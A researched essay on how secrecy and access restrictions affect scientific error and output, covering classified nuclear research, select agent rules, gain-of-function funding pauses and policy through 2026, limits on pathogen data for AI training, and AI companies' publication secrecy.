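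Some of the papers included real checks. In the December issue, R. W. Lamphere, a physicist at Oak Ridge, reported how readily neutrons of different energies split uranium-238. Other groups had already measured this, but Lamphere thought another laboratory should check it independently. He printed his results next to four earlier sets, so any reader could see where they disagreed. At the highest energy compared, his figure was at least 12 percent above all the others, twice the error he thought likely. Lamphere also admitted that air had leaked into the equipment and that the accelerator's schedule was too tight to repeat the affected measurements.

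William Primak of Argonne National Laboratory was more critical of his colleagues in a paper on the energy that builds up in a reactor's graphite as neutrons damage it, reprinted in *Extracts from Nuclear Science and Technology* (1955). He called other researchers' explanations physically unacceptable and showed that most of the existing data were not good enough for detailed analysis. But he also noted that detailed reports of most early studies at the Hanford reactors had not been available, and that summaries had circulated only to a limited group. Although Primak had a clearance and could publish in a journal, he could not see all the evidence.

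The journal did not accept papers on weapons development, so it did not help where secrecy was strictest. Decades later, a young weapons designer at Los Alamos complained that "people can do very bad technical work here and nobody knows". He thought his colleagues mistook 1955 physics for the latest work. The quotation, from a 1990 book by Debra Rosenthal, appears in LASG's *Working with Secrets*. Rosenthal describes him as disgruntled, and he was hoping to leave, so his account may be unfair to the laboratory.

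The Pentagon had a classified journal too, the quarterly *Journal of Defense Research*, which began in 1969. In 1984 a Pentagon board that reviewed periodicals recommended closing it as costly, unnecessary and a security risk. The Defense Science Board (1985) then examined the journal and found its reviewers fairly demanding. They rejected 32 percent of papers, asked for changes to 48 percent and accepted 20 percent unchanged.

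The journal distributed about 1,200 copies, mostly to defense contractors. This worried a Pentagon security official, who thought sending material on so many subjects to so many people violated the spirit of "need to know". A journal needs readers from outside an author's own project to find mistakes, but compartmentalization is meant to keep those readers out. The official later said this concern was not a reason to close the journal, and the Board recommended keeping it.

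The Board's panel met only once, and its members came from the defense research community that the journal served. They called the journal essential but gave no example of an error that its reviewers had caught. The rejection rate shows that the reviewers were selective, but not that they caught errors, because editors also reject papers for being dull or outside a journal's scope.

American intelligence agencies founded a journal for secret cybersecurity research in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*. The agencies said that researchers had previously had no widely recognized, high-quality place to publish such work.

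Rival laboratories are another substitute for outside critics. The United States has had two laboratories that design nuclear weapons since 1952, when Livermore opened in California to compete with Los Alamos. According to APS's *Secrecy and Physics*, Galison thinks the underlying reason for creating Livermore was mistrust between scientists and others involved in nuclear policy, which secrecy had encouraged. Experts at each laboratory had clearances, similar equipment and a motive to find fault with the other's work. However, a laboratory can dismiss its rival's criticism as an attempt to take over its funding.

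### The German graphite measurement

The best-known example of a serious error in secret research comes from Germany's wartime nuclear program. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. In early 1941 Walther Bothe, one of Germany's best experimental physicists, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. His figure was nearly twice the true one for pure carbon, which suggested that a graphite reactor would not work.

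The Germans instead chose heavy water, a scarce material which they had to get from Norway, and never completed a working reactor. The Americans used graphite and had a reactor running by December 1942. Quist, who gives this account, thinks German research would probably have been much more successful with the correct figure. Werner Heisenberg, the German program's most famous physicist, also blamed Bothe's measurement after the war.

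Historians, notably Mark Walker, have corrected this account. Bothe's graphite probably contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that one boron atom per roughly 200,000 carbon atoms doubles the absorption. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognized the problem within months and reported it to the army office in charge of the program. The army's scientists then understood that sufficiently pure graphite would work, but decided that it would cost too much to make and that Norway could supply enough heavy water.

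A colleague inside the secret program therefore found the error before long. The army had the right physics and made its decision on cost, though the decision looks bad in hindsight. Heisenberg may never have learned of Hanle's report, which would be a failure of communication within the program. He may also have found Bothe's mistake a convenient excuse.

American physicists could easily have made the same mistake, and avoided it largely because Szilard suspected boron and pressed manufacturers for purer graphite. They were working in secret too, so the difference between the two programs is poor evidence that secrecy causes errors. The correction also makes it less likely that Germany lost much when American physicists withheld their own measurement, although seeing that figure might have persuaded the German army that pure graphite was worth the money.

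### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s Livermore tried to build a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion in space to power X-ray beams that would destroy Soviet missiles. Hoke's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* reports that Livermore tested an early version, called Excalibur, underground in December 1983. Scientists inside the program later found that some of its measurements were wrong.

The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, examined the problem in *SDI Program* (1986). Everyone involved agreed that the device had produced an X-ray laser beam, but they were unsure how powerful it was. The beam was so intense that it affected the instrument measuring it, which made the calculated power inaccurate. Livermore's own scientists raised questions when they analyzed the data, and the laboratory changed some of its equipment. Livermore presented results to Pentagon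 officials in June 1985 and had to return in July with corrected ones.

The public learned of the dispute that November from the *Los Angeles Times*, which reported that a classified review had criticized the program as early as August 1984. GAO interviewed every critic the newspaper had named. All of them worked on the program or officially reviewed it, and most still supported the research. The newspaper had also named scientists from Los Alamos, the rival laboratory, and from JASON, a group of government scientific advisers. Both groups seem to have scrutinized the program as they were supposed to.

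The corrected briefing came about 19 months after the 1983 test, or 11 months after the doubts began if they began in August 1984. Many errors in published papers go uncorrected for longer. Scientists also had few chances to check the result, because each experiment needed an underground nuclear explosion. A critic at a university could not have repeated it even if the program had been open.

More seriously, senior officials were hearing much more optimistic claims. On December 22, 1983, Edward Teller, who had helped found Livermore, wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told the chief arms negotiator, Paul Nitze, that one laser "the size of an executive desk" might destroy all of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. He was describing a more advanced design, which nobody had yet tested in a nuclear explosion.

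Roy Woodruff, who managed the program, drafted letters to correct both claims. He thought the desk-sized weapon was "not impossible, but very unlikely". According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the letters, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel said that the science adviser was a physicist who knew Teller was an optimist, and that the letter to Nitze improperly discussed funding.

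The case was more complicated than a director silencing an honest critic. Woodruff met the science adviser and spent about two hours with Nitze, though he told GAO he never got to give his views to the national security adviser or the head of the CIA. GAO also found that most of the claims Woodruff objected to resembled Livermore's official statements, including his own. The Livermore scientists GAO consulted disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. A congressman called GAO's report misleading and demanded a retraction, but The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reports that GAO stood by it.

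Secrecy mattered most here because it limited who could answer Teller. In an open field, physicists at universities could have challenged his letters as soon as they heard about them. Officials instead had to rely on people whose laboratory stood to gain from the program. Even GAO could not tell the public why it had concluded that the instrument had no "design flaw", because the reasons were secret.

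Soviet secrecy added to the pressure. The Energy Department argued that it could judge a possible Soviet X-ray laser only by doing the research itself. It used this argument to justify speeding up the American program, which never produced a weapon.

### Psychic spying

From the early 1970s the CIA, and later the military, paid for research on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe distant places by psychic means. Like MKULTRA, the work continued for many years with little outside scrutiny. It had cost about $20 million by 1995, when the CIA hired the American Institutes for Research, a private research organization, to review it.

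Two of the reviewers disagreed about psychic powers. Jessica Utts, a statistician, thought the laboratory experiments had established that they exist. Ray Hyman, a psychologist, agreed that chance could not easily explain the results but did not accept a psychic explanation. He pointed out that in the most recent experiments the project's director had personally judged how well the descriptions matched the targets. He said independent judges and laboratories needed to get the same results before a psychic explanation could be accepted. Hyman also argued that secrecy had deprived the program of the criticism and repetition that public research receives.

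The outside review also examined whether remote viewing had been useful to spies, which the laboratory experiments could not answer. It found that the descriptions were vague and often wrong, and that no agency had ever used them to guide an operation. The review did not settle the scientific argument, but it gave officials a clear reason to stop funding the program, and the CIA ended it.

Part of the research had been public from the start, which allows a rough comparison. The program's physicists published some early experiments in *Nature* in 1974. By 1978 two psychologists in New Zealand, David Marks and Richard Kammann, had found that the transcripts contained clues, such as references to earlier targets, that could help judges match each transcript to the right place. When Marks and Kammann removed the clues, new judges could no longer match the transcripts correctly. The physicists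 replied that their results held up in a similar test.

Publication therefore helped critics identify a specific weakness within four years, while the secret work had no comparable review for more than two decades. But the government kept funding the research for 17 years after the public criticism appeared.

### Trust in secret information

Officials may also be less critical of information because it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. *Want your report to be read and believed?* (Roggeveen, 2013) describes one of them, in which people read two government documents from 1995 about whether to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department wanted to intervene and the National Security Council did not.

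Some participants were told that the State Department's document had been secret, and others were told that the Council's had been. On average, participants rated the information more highly when they believed it was secret. Each document was presented as secret to some participants and as public to others, so a difference in the documents' quality cannot explain the result.

In another experiment in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. They also judged other people's decisions more favorably when those decisions relied on secrets, according to The Dish's *Our Secret Bias*. This gives officials a reason to classify a weak report, since the label alone may make it more persuasive.

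None of these experiments involved science. The effect is probably weaker among experts, because a physicist who checks a calculation has much better evidence of its quality than the classification stamp on the cover. It is more worrying among officials who can't check the calculation themselves, such as an arms negotiator reading about a new laser.

### Errors in open science

Open science has its own sources of error. Hill and Stein's study of protein structures found that scientists rushed the most promising projects and did them less well. This is the best evidence that competition to publish can lower quality, but a less precise structure is not necessarily wrong, and other scientists can see the data and improve the structure. Secret programs can also be competitive. Livermore's scientists needed money for the X-ray laser, and although they were not racing to publish, this need may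 have encouraged exaggeration in much the same way.

Scientists who publish their conclusions may still withhold the data or materials others need to check those conclusions. In 2000, Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists at American universities for *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics*. Among those who had asked other academics for data, materials or further information about published research, 47 percent had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Of the geneticists, 28 percent said such refusals had left them unable to confirm published results.

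Scientists turned down only about 10 percent of requests, so refusals were less common than these figures suggest. Only 12 percent of the geneticists admitted to refusing anyone, perhaps because a few people refused many requests or because some preferred not to mention it. Many of those who refused said that sharing took too much effort. Quist, who cites the survey, notes that others were protecting their chance to publish more papers from the same data, and that scientists with commercial interests were more likely to withhold.

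Secrecy also occurred outside genetics. United Press International's *Scientists study scientific secrecy* (2006) describes two further studies, based on surveys of more than 1,800 life scientists and more than 1,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. David Blumenthal, who led one of the studies, said that nobody can eliminate secrecy completely.

A published paper without its data may therefore get less checking than a classified report whose readers can inspect the equipment. But the geneticists' readers at least knew what was missing and could complain or repeat the experiment, while people outside a secret project usually don't know there is anything to check.

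### A comparison of error rates

No study seems to have compared the number of errors in similar secret and open research. Bothe's graphite and the X-ray laser show that insiders can find important mistakes, sometimes quickly. The X-ray laser and psychic spying also suggest that secrecy makes it harder for doubts to change what a government pays for. But historians know these cases because they became controversial. Errors that a classified journal's reviewers corrected, or that nobody ever found, would leave little public trace.

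The neutron measurements in the old classified journals would suit this comparison. Physicists now know many of these quantities much more accurately, so a researcher could check whether secret or open measurements from the same years came closer to the modern values. The result would not depend on how many people had looked for mistakes at the time. The researcher would have to allow for differences in equipment, since a weapons laboratory might have had a better accelerator than a university.

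## What controls on dangerous biology have cost

Biologists who study dangerous pathogens mostly publish in ordinary journals, whereas secret nuclear laboratories had their own. Governments have rarely tried to block the publication of a biological result. Instead, they control who may handle the organisms and which experiments get funding.

### The select agent rules

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had studied microbiology and was linked to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of microbes. He used a false letterhead that presented his home as a laboratory. When he called to complain that the vials hadn't arrived, he alarmed the staff by describing the experiments he planned. Police later found the vials unopened in his car. Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud, because no law prohibited him from owning the bacteria.

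*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes the rules on select agents and the events that led to them. Morse co-chaired the committee that drew up the framework for these rules, so he is not a neutral judge of them. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received any select agent, but not if they only kept samples. That became a problem in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and politicians, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI wanted a list of every laboratory that had the strain, but the government's list was probably incomplete.

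The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred some people from possessing select agents, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and most citizens of countries the United States considers supporters of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required every laboratory with a select agent to register and secure it, and to submit names and fingerprints for background checks on everyone with access. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval.

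In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how these laws affected research on anthrax and Ebola. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients and is not a select agent. The numbers of anthrax and Ebola papers and authors rose after 2002, new authors arrived faster, and more institutions took part. This happened even though some scientists had publicly announced that they would give up select agent research, and others had expected a few large institutions to take over the field. Many of the new authors didn't stay. Morse suggests they may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

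The bad news was about cost. The table shows the study's figures for papers per million dollars of American funding, as CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports them, and the cost per paper they imply.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
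| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

After the laws, an anthrax paper cost 5.7 times as much and an Ebola paper 2.3 times as much. But a *Klebsiella* paper also cost 1.5 times as much, so research was probably becoming more expensive for other reasons too. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would have risen 1.5-fold without the laws, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

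The Ebola result also depends on whether the losses are compared in absolute numbers or percentages, which makes it weak evidence. Ebola research lost 8 papers per million dollars and *Klebsiella* research lost 9, so comparing absolute losses suggests that the laws did Ebola research no harm. Comparing percentages makes more sense here because *Klebsiella* research started from a much higher level.

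### Whether the rules raised the cost

Funding for select agent research surged after the anthrax letters, at the same time as the new laws. A surge in funding can reduce the number of papers per dollar even without new rules. Suppose a field receives $1 million a year and publishes 17 papers. Congress then raises its budget to $10 million, but the best teams already have grants, so much of the new money goes to less experienced teams and new laboratories. If the field now publishes 60 papers, it produces 6 per million dollars, down from 17.

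The delay between funding and publication makes the problem worse. A grant awarded in 2003 might not lead to a paper until 2006, so the ratio of papers to funding falls while a budget is growing, even if every grant eventually produces as many papers as before. Comparison with *Klebsiella* doesn't correct for any of this, because *Klebsiella* had no comparable role in biodefense. Dias and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not match the funding to specific papers.

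Morse adds that the kind of research may have changed. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive, and the study did not account for the number of these experiments. Universities had also begun requiring scientists to pay more of their salaries from grants, though this should have affected *Klebsiella* research as well.

The study also found that American anthrax researchers wrote fewer papers with foreign partners after 2002. The rules for handling live agents do not easily explain this drop, because it came in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. Collaboration with foreign scientists on Ebola grew.

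Researchers are much surer that the rules slowed them down. Elizabeth Casman, who led the project, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists reported the paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They had to record the exact volume of a sample even when moving drops between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that she got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, while new staff in 2010 waited six to nine months to enter the level below it. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan.

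In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20 percent of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40 percent said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. *Conducting biodefense-related research in a highly regulated academic environment* argues that regulation reduced both the extent and the quality of select agent research. The rising number of papers contradicts the claim about extent, unless the field would have grown even more without the rules. Dias and colleagues did not measure quality.

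*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) reports, based on interviews, that laboratories had let fewer people work with select agents and cut back on visiting scientists to save money. Some institutions had stopped the research altogether. The study included too few interviews to establish how widespread this was, and it found little if any quantitative data on losses such as trained staff or scientific knowledge.

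The rules probably raised the cost of each paper, because guards, cameras and delays cost money. The size of the increase is unknown, but the fivefold figure for anthrax is almost certainly too high. The new money more than offset the loss in total papers, but it might have bought more research under lighter rules.

It is just as hard to measure what the rules prevented. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed only one loss among 3,412 shipments, but without similar records from before the rules, nobody can tell how many thefts the rules stopped. Someone with microbiology training can also find many of the agents in nature. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at an Army laboratory for 30 years, sent the anthrax letters, so keeping outsiders away would not have stopped him. The government later added stricter checks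 on people who work with the 13 most dangerous agents.

In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of the researchers still agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they thought the background check was the most effective part of the rules.

### Better evidence from stem cells and mice

Two studies outside dangerous-pathogen research had better comparison groups. Both measured what happened when a policy changed scientists' access to living materials.

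In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The research was controversial because obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay only for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, which are populations of cells that a laboratory keeps growing and can share with others. Most of these lines were contaminated by mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for medical treatments. Scientists could use private or state money to study new lines, but those who also had federal grants for the approved lines needed a separate laboratory for that work.

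*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tracked citations to 16 important stem cell papers from before the 2001 policy and compared them with citations to early papers on RNA interference, a way of turning genes off. American scientists had helped to pioneer both fields at about the same time, and both had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001. Few researchers could switch between the fields, so the policy was unlikely to affect citations to the RNA interference papers.

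American research that built on the stem cell papers fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank from 2004 to 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, and papers written with foreign partners declined less than purely American ones. Furman and colleagues think the elite universities found other money. Harvard, for example, began a major campaign to raise money from private donors soon after the announcement.

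The estimate measures how far American research fell behind research elsewhere, not how much research the world lost. If British scientists did some of the experiments that Americans would have done, the worldwide loss was smaller. The policy was also an unusual restriction, because it opened the first clear route to federal money for this research. Scientists had expected more generous terms under the previous administration's guidelines, and the disputed election of 2000 had left them uncertain for months. The estimate reflects their response to that uncertainty as well as to the policy itself.

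The recovery in stem cell research depended on ways around the restriction, such as using money from rich donors to build new laboratories. Select agent researchers don't have this option, because the rules on holding Ebola virus apply to a laboratory however it is funded. A similar restriction on pathogens might therefore cause a longer loss, especially if it applied in many countries.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held patent rights over some kinds of genetically engineered mice, including mice bred to develop cancer, and academics had to accept its conditions to use them. Late in the decade NIH reached agreements that made these mice cheaper and easier for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) examined the effect of this easier access by comparing research that built on the affected mice with research on other engineered mice.

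Follow-on research increased significantly, mostly because scientists explored a wider range of questions. In the published version of the study, Aghion and colleagues also report that new researchers entered the field and that the number of newly created mice did not fall. The last finding matters because patent rights are usually defended on the grounds that people would invent less without them.

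If easier access increases the variety of research, tighter access may reduce it, and a count of papers might not show the loss. Dias and colleagues counted anthrax papers and authors but did not measure how varied the research was. A large budget could have paid for many papers on a narrower set of questions, such as vaccines and detection, while the rules discouraged outsiders with unusual ideas.

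### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Fear of what biologists published grew after the anthrax letters. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes research from early 2001 that might have gone largely unnoticed outside the field if the attacks had not followed seven months later. The government first seriously tried to remove details from such papers a decade later, over H5N1 bird flu.

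By 2011, H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin each altered an H5 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The NIH had funded both teams, and they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

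In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked the journals to publish the main findings without the methods or the specific mutations. Officials would share the full details with scientists who had a good reason to see them. Nobody had a system for controlling access to a scientific paper this way. Someone would have had to choose the readers in dozens of countries, stop them from passing the details on, and comply with laws on exports and public records.

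Flu experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 recommended publishing both papers in full. In March, the board read revised versions and reversed its advice, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The measurable effect on publication was a delay of several months. Flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Nobody seems to have compared their output during that year with that of similar scientists, so there is no good estimate of how much research was lost.

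Both sides of the debate over full publication relied on expert judgment. Scientists who wanted it said health officials needed to know the mutations so they could watch for them in wild birds and poultry. Critics doubted this, because the same mutation can behave differently in another strain and many countries sequenced viruses too slowly to use the warning.

The board worried that the details would help someone create a pandemic virus. In the terms of Bostrom's "Information Hazards", redaction could have hidden those details but not the idea, because the experiment's success was already public. Two teams had succeeded within months of each other, so a third skilled team could probably have done the same without the papers. Redaction would therefore mostly have hindered less skilled people.

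### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more dangerous to mammals or more likely to spread among them through the air.

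According to Francis Collins, NIH's director at the time, the pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue, five on flu and five on MERS. These figures don't show how many papers or treatments the pause prevented.

The MERS projects show why the boundary was difficult to draw. Ordinary mice don't become seriously ill with MERS, so scientists testing a drug or vaccine in mice have to change either the mice or the virus. A virus that has adapted to mice has gained a function, even if the change makes it no more dangerous to people. Researchers complained that the pause was blocking work that would help patients, and the exemptions suggest that NIH partly agreed.

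The case for the pause was stronger than the case for redaction had been, because a laboratory accident can cause an outbreak even if nobody intends harm. Earlier in 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and another of the agency's laboratories had accidentally shipped a flu sample that contained H5N1. In 1977, a flu virus almost identical to strains from the 1950s spread around the world, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

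In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated that each year of research on highly transmissible, virulent flu in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the pandemic would kill 20 million people, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths for each year of research, and the experiments would have to save many lives to justify that risk.

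Fouchier replied that these estimates ignored the special precautions in his laboratory and that the real risk was negligible. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the same calculation would give an expected toll of 2 deaths a year instead of 2,000. The argument over the pause therefore depended mostly on a probability that nobody could measure directly, because laboratory pandemics are too rare.

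NIH ended the pause in December 2017, and a government panel began reviewing individual proposals. By early 2019 the panel had approved new flu experiments by both Fouchier and Kawaoka, more than four years after the pause began.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The COVID-19 pandemic made this argument much more bitter. Some people think scientists engineered the virus, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals as the source. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. The White House promised in *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that the order would not impede productive research.

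NIH and other agencies began reviewing and suspending projects before the policy existed. Forty projects were still suspended in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Some of the others were on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. Scientists objected that tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

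The government missed its deadline by almost 11 months, which also annoyed people who wanted tighter limits. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical justification.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared in July. The previous policies had concentrated on a limited list of pathogens. The new one, as Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains, concentrates on the possible consequences of an experiment. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets both of these conditions:

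- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, easier to spread, able to infect new hosts or resistant to treatment.
- It could result in "significant negative societal consequences", which include the uncontrolled spread of a disease and serious damage to agriculture or the economy.

Federal agencies may not fund such research. If it is unclear whether a project falls under the ban, a new independent body reviews it first and aims to finish within 90 days. The ban also covers "mirror" organisms, which are built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life and could in theory threaten all other living things. Scientists disagree about whether to ban research on mirror organisms now.

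The second condition makes it hard to predict which projects the policy will restrict. A scientist might expose tuberculosis bacteria to a new drug to learn how they become resistant, which would produce one of the seven outcomes. Whether the project is legal to fund then depends on how a reviewer judges its possible effects on society. Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, worries that officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly.

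The penalties give scientists a reason to be cautious. Scientists who report a harmless project to the reviewers might lose a few months, but if they fail to recognize a dangerous one, they could lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the projects scientists have declared harmless. A biologist who could study something else might reasonably do so. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

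The American Society for Microbiology also complained that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap the new review body would fill. These are predictions, and several come from people whose own field is restricted. No study has had time to measure the policy's effect on output.

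The government argues on safety grounds that some experiments are too dangerous to run, whatever they might teach. The people who would die in a pandemic also have no say in whether a laboratory takes the risk. But that argument supports banning only experiments that could plausibly start a pandemic. It doesn't justify keeping research on a treatable, slow-moving disease suspended for more than a year, and the policy keeps all the suspensions in force until the agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews.

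The timetable called for the review body to be set up by mid-October 2026 and for guidance to be issued to research institutions by mid-November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) had also proposed new safety rules for research on all biological hazards. NIH said these rules would remove red tape for low-risk work.

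In October NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned its scientists from looking for new viruses in wildlife. According to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), researchers said the ban conflicts with the network's purpose. Supporters of such a ban can argue that people who collect unknown viruses might catch one and bring it back to a city. But without the ban, the network's scientists might have found a dangerous virus before it reached people, so the ban could either prevent an outbreak or leave doctors less prepared for one.

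### Keeping pathogen data away from AI models

The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign organization or country of concern, which leaves open another route to a dangerous organism. Biologists now train AI models on genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, and these models can help design new proteins and even whole viruses. Training on data about human viruses may make a model better at designing a dangerous virus. In one early test, extra training on such data made a model better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

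Some developers therefore leave viral data out of training, but they have to guess which data matter. This also gives limited protection if the data remain online, because someone else can download the model and train it on them. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu argues that legitimate scientists should have access, but that nobody should post the riskiest data where "no one can track who downloads it".

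*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Pannu et al., *Science*, 2026) recommends restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving almost everything else open. A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, divides pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" according to how much the data could add to an AI model's dangerous abilities. The name resembles the biosafety levels that laboratories use for live organisms.

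The most worrying data are often the most useful in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers early experiments on how mutations changed how tightly the virus bound to human cells and how well it avoided antibodies. Vaccine designers wanted those results quickly, and the proposed access levels might have restricted many of them. The post is a thought experiment, so it can't show how long the delays would have been. That would depend on whether approval took an hour or a month, and whether officials could lift the limits in an emergency.

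Data controls should cost less than select agent rules in some ways, since a file needs no guards or special ventilation. But they could affect many more people, because anyone with a computer can analyze a public sequence, while about 13,000 people had approval to handle select agents in 2012. The study of engineered mice suggests that a barrier to access would most discourage newcomers, including computer scientists who have no record in biology and might struggle to prove that they need the data.

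Governments have not yet introduced these tiers, so nobody has measured their effect on research. The *Science* proposal calls for governments to reassess the restrictions regularly. To do that, officials would need to record from the start how long approvals take, whom they refuse and which projects researchers abandon. The select agent rules had been in force for more than 20 years when Berger and colleagues found that hardly anyone had collected such figures.

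## What restrictions do to AI research

Governments have restricted AI research much less than nuclear physics or pathogen research. The companies that build the leading models impose most of the restrictions, mainly to protect trade secrets. They withhold methods and model weights, try to limit what outside evaluators publish, and occasionally hold back a result that could help attackers.

### Methods that companies keep to themselves

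Large AI companies used to publish many of their best ideas. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT, the series of models behind ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Staff also said the laboratory was reluctant to release results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than competing models.

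A six-month delay in publication slows outsiders down somewhat. Withholding unflattering results harms reliability more, because readers then see mostly the successes and can't tell what is missing.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers also changed the questions, so some of the drop may be due to the new questions rather than greater secrecy. The index doesn't measure how much research was lost because companies disclosed less.

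### What a company gains when outsiders build on its papers

A company that stops publishing gives up whatever outsiders would have added to its work. In 1986 two IBM researchers discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Sixteen IBM patents cited their paper, and *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) values those patents at $146 million. It values another 563 IBM patents, which cited follow-on research by outsiders, at about $1.9 billion.

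IBM might have made some of those inventions anyway. Promising discoveries attract both outside scientists and company money, so a simple comparison can't show whether the outsiders helped. Shvadron therefore used the way journals put issues together, which affects how much attention a paper gets but has nothing to do with its quality.

Journals usually group papers into issues in roughly the order they are accepted. When scientists still browsed printed issues, those with famous authors attracted more readers, so a company's paper in one of them got extra attention by luck. Shvadron measured this luck by how widely cited the two most prominent authors of other papers in the issue were, and compared papers from the same journal and year. The prominence of authors in randomly chosen issues made no difference, which supports the method.

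The study covered 1,522 American companies and about 156,000 papers from 1990 to 2012. Shvadron counted follow-on research as papers from outside the company that cited the original, papers that cited those, and papers that cited those in turn. The table shows what the estimates imply for an average paper if follow-on research doubles.

| Outcome for the paper's company authors | Average | With twice the follow-on research |
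|---|---|---|
| They publish again | 50% | 59% |
| They file another patent for the company at least five years later | 30% | 37% |
| They are still publishing for the company at least ten years later | 25% | 33% |

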